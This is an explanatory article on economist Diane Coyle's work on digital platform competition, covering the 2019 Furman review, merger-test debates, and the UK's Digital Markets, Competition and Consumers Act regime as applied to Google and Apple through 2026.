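# Diane Coyle and the Bennett Institute on digital competition and Big Tech regulation

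## Coyle, the Bennett Institute and why digital markets concentrate

Diane Coyle is a British economist who has been the Bennett Professor of Public Policy at the University of Cambridge since 2018. Much of her work is on productivity and economic statistics. She has also worked on and off since 2001 in competition policy, the laws and institutions that aim to keep firms from gaining or abusing power over a market.

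Her main subject there is digital platforms, which connect groups of users, such as searchers and advertisers, and often charge one group nothing. Platforms such as Google's search engine, Facebook and Amazon's marketplace have led their markets for many years, and economists disagree about how much ordinary competition law can do about that. Coyle was on the panel that wrote the 2019 Furman review, which recommended special rules for the largest platforms. Parliament later enacted rules of this kind in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 (DMCC Act).

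### From the Competition Commission to Cambridge

Coyle took a doctorate in economics at Harvard, worked briefly at the Treasury and was economics editor of *The Independent* from 1993 to 2001. Hansard, the official record of Parliament, dates her first appointment to the Competition Commission to 10 September 2001, and she stayed until 2009. The Commission was then the UK body that decided difficult merger cases, but it could not open an inquiry itself. According to the Competition Commission's *Annual Report and Accounts 2005/2006* (2006), the Office of Fair Trading looked at around 200 mergers a year and referred about 15 of them to the Commission. A small group of members, supported by staff, heard each case and could block the merger or make the company sell part of the business. Members included lawyers, accountants, professors and retired executives. WiredGov's *Appointments to the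 Competition Commission Reporting Panel* lists Coyle as an economic consultant and freelance writer.

The Commission's reports for the three years to March 2008 name her in at least five merger inquiries.

| Merger | Report published | Coyle's role | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Francisco Partners and G International (business data networks) | September 2005 | Member | Cleared, with two of five members dissenting |
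| National Express and the Thameslink and Great Northern rail franchise | December 2005 | Chair | Cleared |
| HMV, owner of Waterstone's, and Ottakar's (bookshops) | May 2006 | Member | Cleared |
| Thermo Electron and GV Instruments (laboratory instruments) | May 2007 | Chair | Sale of two product lines |
| Game and Gamestation (video game shops) | January 2008 | Chair | Cleared |

The internet mattered in three of these cases as a source of new rivals. Francisco Partners owned a network over which companies exchanged business documents automatically, and it had bought a competing one. The majority of the group thought that the option of exchanging data directly over the internet would restrain the merged firm. In the bookshop case, internet sellers and supermarkets already had the lowest prices on best-sellers, according to the Competition Commission's *Annual Report and Accounts 2006/2007*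 (2007). The Competition Commission's *Annual Report and Accounts* for 2007/08 called the video games decision "finely balanced". The group expected shoppers to move to other retailers, including online shops, if the merged chain raised its prices. These were group decisions, so they reveal little about Coyle's own reasoning, but they show that she practised merger control in a setting where the arrival of the internet usually meant more competition.

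In 2014 the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) took over the Commission's functions, and it too uses outside members, known as its panel, to decide its hardest cases. CMA staff first assess a merger in phase 1. If the case goes to an in-depth phase 2 inquiry, a group of at least three panel members decides it independently (CMA, 2016). Panel groups also decide in-depth market investigations and some appeals against regulators. The business secretary appoints members for up to eight years. On 1 September 2026 the CMA announced 12 new appointments and put the number of panel members at 22.

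Coyle's CV, published by the Bennett School of Public Policy, lists her as an academic adviser to the CMA in 2021–22 and again from 2023 to 2026, and lists no seat on the panel. Advisers offer expertise but don't vote on mergers, so her time as a decision-maker in competition cases ended in 2009.

Ministers have proposed moving phase 2 merger decisions from the panel to a sub-committee of the CMA's board that would include some independent members, as the consultancy Frontier Economics explains in its response to the plan. The law firm Cleary Gottlieb, in its *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation*, expects specialists to decide more consistently but warns that the change would remove a check on a body that investigates, prosecutes and judges.

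Coyle joined the Bennett Institute for Public Policy, a Cambridge research centre, in 2018 and directs research there. By October 2025 it had become the Bennett School of Public Policy. The school's profile of her, *Professor Diane Coyle*, gives the question behind all her work as what it means for an economy to improve, and who benefits. Competition is one part of that work, along with public infrastructure, natural resources and the measurement of GDP.

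She also discloses links to two companies whose platforms her work covers. Her CV lists a place on a Google academic advisory group in 2025–26 and a 2022 research project she led, "Progress in the Modern Economy", funded by Meta. It gives no sums or terms for either. The Google role overlaps with her advice to the CMA, which regulates Google. The Furman review and her 2018 paper on platforms both came out before either link began.

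### How a digital market tips

A market tips when it moves towards one dominant firm that rivals then struggle to displace. This happens partly because a search engine or social network costs a great deal to build but very little to provide to each additional user. A hypothetical service that costs £100 million a year, plus 10p for each user, would cost £100.10 per user with one million users but only £2.10 with 50 million. The larger firm can charge less, or spend more on improving the service, and still make money.

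Steelworks and car factories also have high fixed costs, as did the instrument makers in the Thermo Electron case, where the time and expense of developing a product kept newcomers out. But a factory eventually reaches capacity, and producing more then requires another factory, whereas software has no capacity limit, or at least a much higher one.

Digital markets also have network effects, which make a service more valuable to each user as more people use it. The data networks in the Francisco Partners case were a simple example, since small companies tended to join whichever network their trading partners preferred. On many platforms, the effect runs between two groups instead. Advertisers prefer platforms with more readers, and readers prefer platforms with fuller listings.

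The Competition Commission found this second pattern in printed classified directories in 2006, in an inquiry that did not involve Coyle. Three publishers took 98% of the revenue. The largest was Yell, which published the Yellow Pages. The Commission found that network effects reinforced Yell's lead, because a rival had to spend heavily to attract users before advertisers would follow. A price cap had held Yell's advertising rates down since 1996, and the Commission kept a cap in place because it expected prices to rise without one.

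An invented example shows how a modest lead can grow. Suppose ten million people choose between two free messaging services of equal quality, and each person values a service at £1 a year for every million people on it. Service A has 5.5 million users and service B has 4.5 million. A is then worth £1 a year more to each person, so anyone choosing afresh picks A. Once a million people have moved from B to A, the gap is £3. When A has nine million users and B has one million, the gap is £8, and nobody on A has a reason to switch alone unless B's quality is worth over £8 a year more to them. If B were better, the people on A might all be happier there, but they would have to move together.

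Data can widen the lead further. A search engine with more users collects more data on searches and clicks, which helps it rank results, and better results attract more users. The Competition Commission also investigated an offline example, home credit, again without Coyle in the group. Home credit firms made small loans and collected repayments at the door. Each firm knew which of its own customers paid on time, but its competitors did not. The largest lender had about 60% of the market, and the Commission estimated that borrowers overpaid by at least £75 million a year, partly because competitors lacked this information. It ordered all but the smallest lenders to share payment records through credit reference agencies.

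The strength of the data effect varies considerably. A borrower's payment history is clearly useful to a lender. A search engine that has already handled a common query a million times gains little from handling it again, though it may still gain from rare queries. Data alone therefore may not tip a market, and whether it adds much to the effects of scale and networks has to be judged case by case.

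Not every market with network effects ends up with one firm. People may use several services at once, as drivers do when they take fares through two ride-hailing apps. They may also want different things, which leaves room for smaller, more specialised platforms. Market rules can also reduce a larger service's advantage. Interoperability lets rival services work together through common technical standards, as email providers do. If users of B could exchange messages with users of A, each service would give access to all ten million people. The £8 gap would disappear, and B could win customers by being slightly better. Data mobility, a user's ability to move personal data from one service to another, similarly makes it easier to leave a service.

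### Why the usual tools fail on platforms

In March 2018, Coyle examined how an authority should judge such markets in *Practical competition policy tools for digital platforms*, the Bennett Institute's working paper 01/2018. The *Antitrust Law Journal* published the article in 2019. Coyle (2018) wrote that the traditional tools of competition policy are "difficult to interpret" when a platform serves several groups at once.

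Before an authority can say that a firm dominates a market, it has to decide which products belong in that market. In the standard test, the authority imagines that one company controls a set of products and asks whether that company would gain from a lasting price rise of 5 to 10%. If the rise would lose money because too many customers would switch to other products, the set is too narrow and the authority adds those products. The Competition Commission applied this reasoning to eggs in 2007. It found that most retailers seemed reluctant to replace British eggs with imports even if the British price went up by 5%, so it treated the market as national.

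The calculation is simple when the price is positive. Suppose 1,000 customers each pay £100 for something that costs £60 to supply, giving a profit of £40,000. A 5% price rise lifts the margin on each sale from £40 to £45, so the company makes more profit as long as it loses no more than 11% of its customers and keeps at least 889. With a 10% rise, the margin is £50 and the company breaks even at 800 customers, a loss of 20%. In general, the break-even loss is t/(t + m), where t is the price rise and m the original margin, both as fractions of the original price.

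The test doesn't work for a search engine that charges its users nothing. Raising a price of zero by 5% or 10% leaves it at zero, so nobody leaves and the authority learns nothing about where searchers would go. The formula also fails, because m is a fraction of the price, which is zero.

There are ways around this, but each has problems. An authority could run the test on advertisers, who do pay. Their reaction would help to define a market for advertising, but would not show whether searchers have a good alternative. The two sides also affect each other, since an advertising slot loses value when searchers leave. The authority could instead consider how searchers would react to a small fall in quality, such as slower results or more adverts, but there is no agreed unit for measuring a 5% fall in a search engine's quality.

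A zero price also makes other tests less reliable. A price below cost can be a sign that a firm is trying to drive out rivals, but it is normal for a platform funded by advertising.

Coyle saw measurement at a single moment as part of the problem, but she gave more weight to the difference between static effects, on today's prices and choices, and dynamic effects, on what firms invent and who enters the market later. She acknowledged that platforms bring consumers large benefits and grew through innovation and competition *for* the market, in which firms compete to become the leader rather than just for a share of sales. Yell's history supports her view. Its network effects protected it from other printed directories, and in 2006 the Commission left online advertising out of the market because few customers were switching to it. Yell printed its last Yellow Pages in 2019, after search engines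 had taken over its role.

Coyle proposed keeping the consumer welfare standard, under which an authority judges conduct by its effect on consumers and does not treat a firm's size as harmful in itself, but applying it with a focus on innovation. A free and popular search engine can look harmless if the authority considers only what people pay today. A focus on innovation leads it to ask whether the company's conduct keeps better services from reaching users. This seems the right question for a market that has tipped, where the main hope of change is a newcomer with something better. It is harder to answer, though, because an authority can collect prices but cannot observe a product that nobody built. A wrong guess could punish the company whose innovation created the market. Coyle expected both regulation and enforcement to remain controversial until economists had a systematic way to assess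 competition between platforms.

Another difficulty is that enforcement normally begins after a firm has done something wrong, and a case can take years to prove. In the messaging example, a ruling that arrives when A already has nine million users does little for B, even if B wins. This delay is the main argument for ex ante regulation, which sets rules in advance for named firms instead of penalising them after a breach of competition law is proved. A paper from King's College London, written after the Furman review, describes a growing view that merger control and after-the-fact enforcement are poorly equipped for digital platforms and that reform should probably include ex ante regulation. Yell's price cap, a precedent from outside the digital world, applied to one named company without any finding that it had broken the law.

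## The 2019 Furman review and the rival answers to platform power

Philip Hammond, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, set up the Digital Competition Expert Panel in September 2018. Jason Furman, a Harvard professor who had been President Obama's chief economic adviser, chaired it, and its report is usually known as the Furman review. The UK government's *Digital Competition Expert Panel* (2019) lists the other members as Coyle, Amelia Fletcher, Philip Marsden and Derek McAuley. Their expertise covered economics, competition policy, law and computer science. Hammond asked them to examine the rise of a few large companies in markets such as search and social media, how those companies' mergers should be handled, and how to assess harm to consumers who pay nothing.

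The Digital Competition Expert Panel took written evidence from more than 60 experts and organisations and held 11 round tables. It published its conclusions in *Unlocking digital competition* in March 2019. The panel found that competition in many digital markets was too weak, but that the right policies could make it stronger. It disagreed with people who think there is already enough competition, and with those who see platforms as natural monopolies that need the kind of regulation applied to electricity networks.

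The evidence of concentration was strongest for search. Google accounted for over 92% of the UK page views that came from search engines in December 2018, and it had led the market for more than a decade. AltaVista had previously led for two years and Lycos for one. Google and Facebook together took an estimated 54% of the £11.55 billion that advertisers spent online in the UK in 2017. These figures are only indicative, because the panel did not have time to define each market properly. The panel also found markets where several firms compete, such as online dating and financial price comparison.

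The panel was optimistic because it thought some of this concentration comes from technical choices. Without common standards, for example, everyone might need the same email provider, and email would look like a natural monopoly.

### How the recommendations would help a newcomer

The central recommendation of the panel's 20 was a digital markets unit that would write and enforce rules for the largest platforms. Ministers could make it a new body or put it inside the CMA or Ofcom, the communications regulator. The panel wanted the unit to work out rules with the industry where possible, but also to have legal powers to impose them, because a dominant firm has little reason to agree to anything that would help a future competitor.

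Most of these powers would apply only to firms with strategic market status, meaning lasting market power over a bottleneck that other businesses depend on to reach customers. The unit would review its list of these firms every three to five years. Keeping the list short would spare newcomers the cost of complying with rules meant for much larger companies.

A code of conduct would set rules for how the listed firms treat businesses that depend on them. The draft principles covered fair access, fair rankings and the freedom to use other routes to customers. For example, a new price-comparison site might get most of its visitors from a search engine that then launches its own comparison service and puts it at the top of the page. Some major European Commission cases in digital markets had taken seven years or more, and the new site could be out of business by then. The panel wanted the unit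 to resolve such disputes in weeks or months.

Data mobility would make it easier for a newcomer to win over existing users. European data protection law already let people request a copy of their data, but it did not require common technical standards or a continuous feed. The panel's model was Open Banking, under which the CMA made the largest banks share account data with approved companies at a customer's request. By early 2019, about 200 organisations were seeking approval to provide account information services.

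People who move their photos or purchase history to another social network still leave their friends behind. Open standards address this more directly by letting people on different services communicate. The UK government's *Tech giants do not face enough competition* (2019) gave the example of an app that would combine a person's content from several social networks and let them message friends who use different apps. But a closed system can be easier to update and can offer stronger privacy guarantees, so the panel wanted the unit to decide on open standards market by market.

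Data openness would require a large platform to give competitors access to some of its anonymised or non-personal data. A new search engine could then learn from past searches without first attracting millions of users. The panel pointed to Transport for London, whose free travel data helped companies such as Citymapper build journey-planning apps. Deloitte estimated the benefits and savings at up to £130 million a year. But Transport for London is a public body and has little to lose if someone builds a better app. A private platform that has to share its data may invest less in collecting it, and the panel advised more caution with this tool than with the others.

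The remaining recommendations mostly concerned existing competition law. The panel wanted the CMA to use temporary orders more often during cases, and it wanted narrower grounds for appeal. It also called for tougher merger control, so that large companies would be less likely to buy promising newcomers that might have challenged them. Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft had made over 400 acquisitions in ten years, and no authority had blocked any of them. The panel recommended that firms with strategic market status tell the CMA about every planned acquisition.

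Authorities had blocked none of these firms' 400 deals, so the panel reasoned that they could not have blocked any harmless ones but had probably allowed some harmful ones. The lack of blocked deals is only limited evidence that harmful ones got through, since authorities would also have blocked none if all 400 were harmless. The panel itself thought the large majority were harmless or beneficial, and it did not reassess individual cases.

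### The balance of harms test

The panel's most radical recommendation was to change the standard for blocking a merger. In an in-depth phase 2 inquiry, the CMA has to decide whether a merger is more likely than not to cause a substantial lessening of competition. The panel thought this test gave too little weight to the size of the possible harm.

Suppose a platform wants to buy a start-up. There is a 40% chance that the start-up would have become a serious competitor, in which case the merger would cost consumers £1 billion. There is a 60% chance that it would not have, in which case the merger would benefit them by £100 million through a better product. Harm is less likely than not, so the deal passes the existing test. But the expected loss is £400 million (40% of £1 billion) and the expected gain is £60 million (60% of £100 million), so consumers lose £340 million on average.

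The panel's "balance of harms" test would let the CMA block this merger. If p is the probability of harm, H its size and B the benefit when no harm occurs, the expected loss exceeds the expected gain when p is above B/(B + H). Here that threshold is 100/1,100, or about 9%, which is far below 50%, so the test could change merger policy substantially.

Facebook's purchase of Instagram for $1 billion in 2012 was the panel's main example. The Office of Fair Trading cleared it after a phase 1 review. It might have been hard to show, even in a longer inquiry, that Instagram would probably become a rival to Facebook, although losing such a rival could do great harm. The panel did not say the decision was wrong under the rules of the time. Nobody knows how Instagram would have developed without Facebook's money and expertise.

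The CMA did not want the new test. In *Digital Competition Expert Panel recommendations*, Andrea Coscelli (2019), then its chief executive, welcomed the digital markets unit but called the test a "fundamental shift in merger policy". He doubted that the CMA could apply it transparently and robustly, and thought that more active use of the existing law would deal with much of the problem. His practical objection is serious, because the CMA would have to estimate the value of competition that may never happen. In some cases, though, a rough estimate would be enough. In the example above, blocking the merger is the better choice as long as the possible loss is more than £150 million, so the answer would be the same even if the £1 billion estimate were six times too high.

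The government never adopted the test, but it considered another way to make mergers easier to block. The CMA's *Appendix F*, part of the Digital Markets Taskforce's advice to ministers in December 2020, recommended a separate merger regime for firms with strategic market status. Ministers then proposed letting the CMA block these firms' mergers at phase 2 if there was a "realistic prospect" of a substantial lessening of competition, according to Oxera's *Assessment of proposals for an SMS merger regime in the UK* (2021). This would have lowered the probability of harm needed to block a merger, without taking the size of the harm into account.

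Two more invented deals make the difference between the tests clearer. The table is based on the assumptions that each possible loss comes from a substantial lessening of competition and that a 40% chance counts as a realistic prospect.

| Possible outcomes for consumers | Expected result | More likely than not | Realistic prospect | Balance of harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of losing £1 billion, 60% chance of gaining £100 million | Loss of £340 million | Clear | Block | Block |
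| 40% chance of losing £50 million, 60% chance of gaining £100 million | Gain of £40 million | Clear | Block | Clear |
| 60% chance of losing £50 million, 40% chance of gaining £200 million | Gain of £50 million | Block | Block | Block |

The "realistic prospect" test blocks the second deal even though consumers would gain from it on average. A pure comparison of expected gains and losses would allow the third deal, in the last row, but the panel said that any merger that failed the existing test would also fail its proposed one. The change could therefore only increase the number of mergers at risk.

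Ministers dropped the lower standard in May 2022, as LexBlog (2022) reported. Mondaq's *UK government publishes its proposals for a new pro-competition regime* attributes the decision to feedback that the standard would be too burdensome and might reduce investment in the UK. The government kept the duty to report acquisitions and planned a new threshold that would let the CMA examine more deals. The UK government's *Annex 3* (2023) described the problem as gaps in the CMA's jurisdiction. The reporting duty and new threshold affect which mergers the CMA sees, but not how much evidence it needs to block one.

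The panel had more success in asking the CMA to rewrite its guidance on assessing mergers, a change that needed no new law. The CMA's *Merger Assessment Guidelines* name the Furman review among the reports that informed the revision.

### The case for breaking up the platforms

A few days before the panel reported, Elizabeth Warren, a US senator then seeking the Democratic presidential nomination, called for breaking up the largest technology companies. Under her plan, a company with at least $25 billion in annual revenue could not both run a marketplace and own businesses that traded on it. Amazon, for example, would have had to separate its marketplace from its own-brand products. Warren also wanted to reverse some past mergers, including Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp.

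The main argument for separation is that it removes a company's reason to favour its own products. A code of conduct leaves that incentive in place and relies on a regulator to notice when the company acts on it. This is difficult when the company can change its rankings at any time and knows far more about them than the regulator does. The panel acknowledged that regulators are at an "enormous informational disadvantage" and that the companies they oversee may capture them. Reversing a merger would also create a competitor that already has users.

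Coyle summarised the review in the Bennett School's *Making Digital Competition Possible* (2019). She mentioned Warren's proposal without replying to it directly, but stressed that "massive scale brings large benefits as well as potential costs". Those benefits are one reason a break-up is not simple. In the previous section's messaging example, each person valued a service at £1 a year for every million people on it. If a network of ten million users were split into two unconnected halves, each user would lose £5 of value a year, and the market could then tip again.

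The report that Coyle signed made the same choice more explicitly. The panel called its rules a more targeted solution than changing the law to drive break-ups. It also rejected the wider movement in US antitrust that treats a company's size alone as evidence of a problem, because it thought that approach could discourage activity that benefits consumers.

These replies work better against some break-ups than others. Instagram and Facebook already had separate networks, so selling Instagram would not divide either group of users. Separating Amazon's marketplace from its own products would not make the marketplace smaller for other sellers, although the two businesses could lose some of the savings from being run together. On the other hand, separating a search engine from its shopping service would make it fairer to shopping sites but would not create another search engine, and the existing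 one would still have over 90% of searches.

Break-ups can also be slow. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Facebook, now called Meta, in 2020 to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. In November 2025, Judge James Boasberg ruled against the agency because it had not shown that Meta still had a monopoly, given rivals such as TikTok.

### Existing law and Tirole's middle course

TikTok's growth supports the case for relying on existing antitrust law. In 2019 the Furman panel doubted that the dominant platforms would face serious threats without a change in policy. Some who gave evidence disagreed, arguing that the risk of being replaced keeps platforms innovating. They pointed out that Facebook had overtaken MySpace and Google had overtaken AltaVista.

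Defenders of existing law can also argue that the UK had barely tried it. By 2019 the CMA had brought one case about abuse of dominance in digital markets and had never used its expanded power to issue temporary orders. It could have used these tools more before Parliament created new ones. Antitrust law also requires an authority to prove that a particular practice is harmful, whereas a general rule may ban useful practices along with harmful ones. Even a well-designed rule can become a burden when the technology changes.

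Many founders and investors hope to sell to a larger company, and Uber told the panel that making such sales harder could reduce early funding for start-ups. The panel expected the effect to be negligible because most acquisitions would still go ahead. That seems plausible if the CMA can pick out the few harmful deals, but investors may also worry about the deals it gets wrong.

Coyle's answer rested on the same concern as her 2018 paper, that today's benefits have to be weighed against innovative services that may never appear. The panel added that technology alone may not have brought down earlier leaders, and it thought that antitrust cases against IBM and Microsoft had helped new companies emerge. But it considered antitrust too slow to be enough on its own. Contested cases that the CMA completed between 2014 and 2017 took 39 months on average, and each decision dealt with facts too narrow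 to give other firms much guidance. Coscelli, whose staff brought these cases, agreed that enforcement was no longer enough and that some form of ex ante regulation would probably be needed.

Another option was to make antitrust law tougher. AlixPartners' *Unlocking digital competition* (2019) contrasts the Furman review with a report by advisers to the European Commission, published a few weeks later. The advisers suggested lowering the standard of proof in merger cases and, for some kinds of conduct, making the company show that it had done no harm. They did not propose ex ante regulation. Their changes would speed up enforcement, but companies would still have to wait for individual cases to learn what the law allowed.

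AlixPartners, a consultancy, said the Furman review "presents itself as a sensible middle course". Jean Tirole, the French economist who won the Nobel prize in 2014, had described a middle course of his own in a 2018 interview with the news site Quartz. He doubted that authorities could break up technology companies as they had once broken up telephone monopolies, because the essential part of a digital business changes too quickly to separate cleanly. He proposed "participative antitrust", in which companies or other parties suggest rules and the authority gives its opinion on them. This would give businesses some certainty while still allowing the rules to change with the technology.

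The panel cited Tirole's view that authorities should be bolder, even if they occasionally block a harmless merger. Its plan for the unit to develop rules with the industry is also close to his. The main difference is that the panel wanted the unit to be able to impose a rule when the companies would not agree to one. Coyle does not seem to have replied to Tirole separately, and she had little to dispute beyond this point. Her panel's version is stronger where a platform would lose from cooperating, for example by having to connect its users to a competitor, while Tirole's is less likely to lock in a bad rule.

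### "The Public Option"

In *The Public Option*, Coyle (2022) argued that tougher regulation may reduce some of the harms of digital platforms but does not deal with the cause of those harms, the platforms' advertising-based business model. Platforms sell people's attention to advertisers, so they use algorithms to promote whatever gets the most clicks. Coyle was concerned about the effect on political debate as well as on markets. She proposed a public service competitor that would put pressure on the commercial platforms to compete in other ways.

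The closest British precedent is the BBC, which gets most of its money from a licence fee and carries no advertising on its UK channels. Coyle was vice-chair of the BBC Trust, then its governing body. A public social network could work similarly. It could, for example, rank posts by how useful or reliable people found them, and it would not lose revenue if users spent less time on it. If enough people preferred this, commercial networks would have to respond.

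Most of this adds to the Furman review. The panel had the task of improving competition and left wider social questions, such as harmful content, to others. A public competitor would not help a small retailer whose products Amazon had placed too low in its search results, so the code of conduct would still be needed.

But the paper also corrects one of the review's expectations. The panel hoped that stronger competition would lead platforms to offer better privacy and quality, and in her 2019 summary Coyle said that it would restrain at least some of their bad behaviour. This may not happen if all the competitors depend on advertising. Suppose two social networks each earn 1p for every minute a user spends on them, and one stops promoting posts that make people angry. If each of its users then moves ten minutes a day to the other network, it loses 10p per user each day to its rival, so competition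 discourages the improvement. The review did allow for other business models, such as paid newsfeeds without adverts that could draw on posts from several networks, but it did not treat advertising as the main problem.

A public network would have its own problems. Ministers might try to influence what it showed people, and its funding could put the private newcomers that the review was meant to help at a disadvantage. It would also start with no users. Unless the large networks had to connect with it through open standards, people who joined could not use it to reach their friends on those networks, however good the service was.

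## The UK regime in practice and the dispute over growth

The DMCC Act became law in May 2024 and its rules for digital markets took effect in January 2025, almost six years after the Furman panel reported. The Digital Markets Unit, which runs the regime, is part of the CMA. By early December 2026 the CMA had given strategic market status (SMS) to Google and Apple, imposed three conduct requirements on Google and proposed four more. Ministers had replaced the CMA's chair and asked the CMA to use its new powers in ways that support growth. Coyle thinks weak enforcement will hold growth back, because new companies cannot expand in markets that the largest companies have closed off.

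### From designation to fines

Under the *Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024*, a firm has SMS only in a named digital activity, so the CMA can regulate Google's search engine without regulating its email service. To qualify, the firm must have a turnover of more than £1 billion in the UK or £25 billion worldwide, according to the CMA's *How the UK’s digital markets competition regime works*. Turnover from all its activities counts, so this condition mainly excludes smaller companies.

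The firm must also have "substantial and entrenched" market power in the activity, which the CMA judges by looking at least five years ahead. Finally, it needs a position of strategic significance. It can meet this condition through its size in the activity, the number of other businesses that depend on it, its ability to extend its power into other activities, or its influence over how other firms behave. Because one of these is enough, a firm with an entrenched lead in a large market will usually qualify.

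The CMA normally has nine months to investigate and must consult the public before it decides. If it misses the deadline, the law treats it as having decided against designation. Designation lasts five years, and the CMA must begin a new investigation at least nine months before it expires. The CMA never has to show that the firm has broken competition law.

Designation alone does little to change a firm's behaviour. To change it, the CMA can impose conduct requirements, which must promote fair dealing, open choices, or trust and transparency. They must also be proportionate and of a type the Act permits, such as a duty to trade on fair terms or a ban on favouring the firm's own products. A firm under investigation for a breach can argue that its conduct benefits users enough to be exempt, although A&O Shearman, in *New UK digital markets regime*, expects that to be hard to prove.

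Pro-competition interventions can go further than conduct requirements. If the CMA finds that something about the activity is harming competition, it can order changes such as interoperability or make the firm sell part of its business, as Hausfeld's *UK Digital Markets Competition Regime now in force* explains. All the formal rules so far have been conduct requirements.

The Act also has a procedure for disputes over payment. If a firm breaks a duty to offer fair payment terms and other remedies fail, the CMA can ask each side for a final offer and choose one of them. Suppose a publisher asks for £10 million, a platform offers £2 million and the CMA thinks £5 million would be fair. If the CMA picks the offer closer to £5 million, the platform wins. The publisher would have won by asking for £7 million, so both sides have a reason to make moderate offers.

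The CMA can fine a firm that breaks a conduct requirement up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. The firm can appeal against the size of a fine on the merits, but for most other decisions the tribunal considers only whether the CMA acted lawfully and rationally.

Much of the regime comes from the Furman review, including the short list of regulated firms, the rules of conduct and the narrow grounds for appeal. The main difference is on mergers. The panel wanted designated firms to report every acquisition, but they have to report only deals with a UK connection that are worth at least £25 million, and the CMA judges these by the ordinary test. The power to force a sale, however, goes further than the panel wanted, because the panel preferred targeted rules to break-ups.

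### The rules for Google and Apple

The CMA gave Google strategic market status in general search, including search advertising, on 10 October 2025, according to its *Google's general search and search advertising services*. On 22 October it gave Apple and Google the same status for their mobile platforms, which include the phone's operating system, app store and browser. The group that oversaw the search case and made some of its decisions included the CMA's chief executive, its director for digital markets and one panel member, whereas only panel members decide phase 2 merger inquiries.

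The table lists every conduct requirement that the CMA had imposed or proposed by early December 2026.

| Subject | Firm and activity | What the firm must do | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publisher controls | Google, search | Let publishers keep their content out of AI features, and credit and link to content that it uses | Imposed 3 June 2026, with nine months to comply |
| Fair ranking | Google, search | Rank unpaid results by objective criteria, give notice of significant changes and handle complaints | Imposed 17 June 2026, with six months to comply |
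| Data portability | Google, search | Let users send their search data to authorised companies | Imposed 17 June 2026, with three months to comply |
| Choice screens | Google, search | Ask Android and Chrome users to choose a search service, then prompt them every year | Revised proposal 23 September 2026 |
| Steering | Apple, mobile | Let apps direct users elsewhere to pay | Proposed 30 June 2026 |
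| Steering | Google, mobile | Let apps direct users elsewhere to pay | Proposed 30 June 2026 |
| Contactless access | Apple, mobile | Let other developers use the iPhone's contactless chip on fair terms | Proposed 20 October 2026 |

The CMA (2026) expected to decide on choice screens by the end of the year. It had also proposed designating Microsoft for its business software, with a final decision due by 13 February 2027 (CMA, *Proposed decision*, 2026).

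The three rules in force differ in how much they change. The data rule gives legal backing to a tool Google already offered voluntarily, as the CMA acknowledges. The fair ranking rule addresses the Furman panel's concern about a search engine that pushes a rival comparison site down the page. But it doesn't cover sponsored results, so a site could keep its fair ranking and still lose visitors to the adverts above it.

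The steering proposals could have the largest direct effect on revenue. Suppose a game sells an item for £10 and the app store takes a 30% commission, leaving the developer with £7. If the developer can send the player to its own website, it might pay 30p for card processing plus a fee to the app store. With a 15% fee, it would keep £8.20. With a 27% fee, which Apple set for such purchases in the United States in 2024, it would keep £7, the same as before. The right to steer users therefore does little for developers without some control over the fee.

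The CMA proposed that the fee be lower than current commissions, according to Stanciuc's *UK regulator proposes letting developers steer users off Apple and Google payments* (2026). Apple objected that the proposal was "highly intrusive" and amounted to price regulation, according to iClarified's *Apple Tells UK Regulator App Store Proposals Constitute Price Regulation* (2026). A limit on a fee is a form of price regulation, like Yell's advertising cap, but that doesn't make it wrong. The harder question is how to set the limit. The platforms want the fee to reflect the value of their services, while many developers say any fee should reflect cost. A value-based fee is circular, because access to iPhone users is worth more to a developer when there is no other way to reach them. A cost-based fee would avoid this but might leave too little return on the original investment in the platform.

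The CMA accepted voluntary commitments on less contentious matters. It says Apple and Google promised to review and rank apps fairly and not to make unfair use of data about other developers' apps, and Apple promised a fair process for developers who request access to iPhone functions. These commitments took effect on 1 April 2026, seven weeks after the CMA published them for comment. By comparison, Google will have had almost 11 months between the first consultation on the fair ranking requirement and the deadline for complying with it. Commitments are quicker, but a firm may volunteer only what it can easily give up. The CMA would also have to impose a formal requirement before it could fine a firm for breaking the same promise.

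There is very little evidence yet of the regime's effects. Will Hayter, the CMA's executive director for digital markets, said in a September speech that developers had begun to use Apple's new process for requesting access (Hayter, 2026, *On track*). Apple and Google had to submit their first compliance reports by 30 September, and Ashfords, in *Apple and Google commit to app store reforms*, expected a first CMA update before the end of 2026. Of the three formal requirements, only data portability had reached its deadline by early December. No published figures show that the regime has lowered prices, brought in new entrants or changed market shares, and it would be surprising if any did this early.

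The three rules take between 20 and 26 months from the opening of the search investigation in January 2025 to their compliance deadlines. That is faster than the CMA's contested competition cases, which used to take 39 months on average, and later disputes should take less time because the rules will already exist. But the regime doesn't yet settle disputes in weeks or months, as the Furman panel hoped such a system would.

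### The new chair and the steer

In January 2025, ministers removed Marcus Bokkerink as chair of the CMA and appointed Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon in the UK, as interim chair. The government said it wanted regulators to make pro-business decisions that would raise growth and living standards.

In May 2025, the government issued a new strategic steer, a statement of priorities that the CMA should take into account. Ministers asked the CMA to support growth and international competitiveness in the eight sectors of the government's industrial strategy, which include digital technology, and to use the digital regime "independently, flexibly, proportionately and collaboratively" (quoted by Hayter). A spokesperson quoted in Decision Marketing's *CMA ‘must bring dominant US tech giants to heel* said the government was determined to strengthen competition and presented the steer as part of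 that effort.

The government has a reasonable case for the steer. Google, Apple and Microsoft supply tools that much of the economy uses, so a badly designed rule could raise costs for many businesses. A company may also invest less in a country if it cannot predict what the regulator will demand. Hayter defended it on similar grounds and argued that being proportionate "doesn't mean being timid".

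The Act already required conduct requirements to be proportionate, so the effect of the request depends largely on how the CMA interprets it. In May 2026, Mozilla and other companies and campaigners called in an open letter for faster enforcement. The Balanced Economy Project, a campaign group that signed the letter, accused the CMA in *BEP Joins 17 Signatories* of treating the steer as a reason to be lenient with dominant firms. Several signatories, including the search engine DuckDuckGo, compete with the designated firms and would gain from tougher rules.

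The CMA's actions after the steer give some support to each side. It made all three designations, imposed all three requirements and opened the Microsoft investigation after May 2025, so the steer did not stop the regime. But according to its *Apple’s mobile platform*, the CMA had expected to begin consulting on conduct requirements for that platform from autumn 2025, and the first such consultation began on 30 June 2026. Hayter's claim that the CMA was doing what it had said it would do is therefore too generous on timing. The delay might reflect the steer, the work on voluntary commitments, or the difficulty of the subject.

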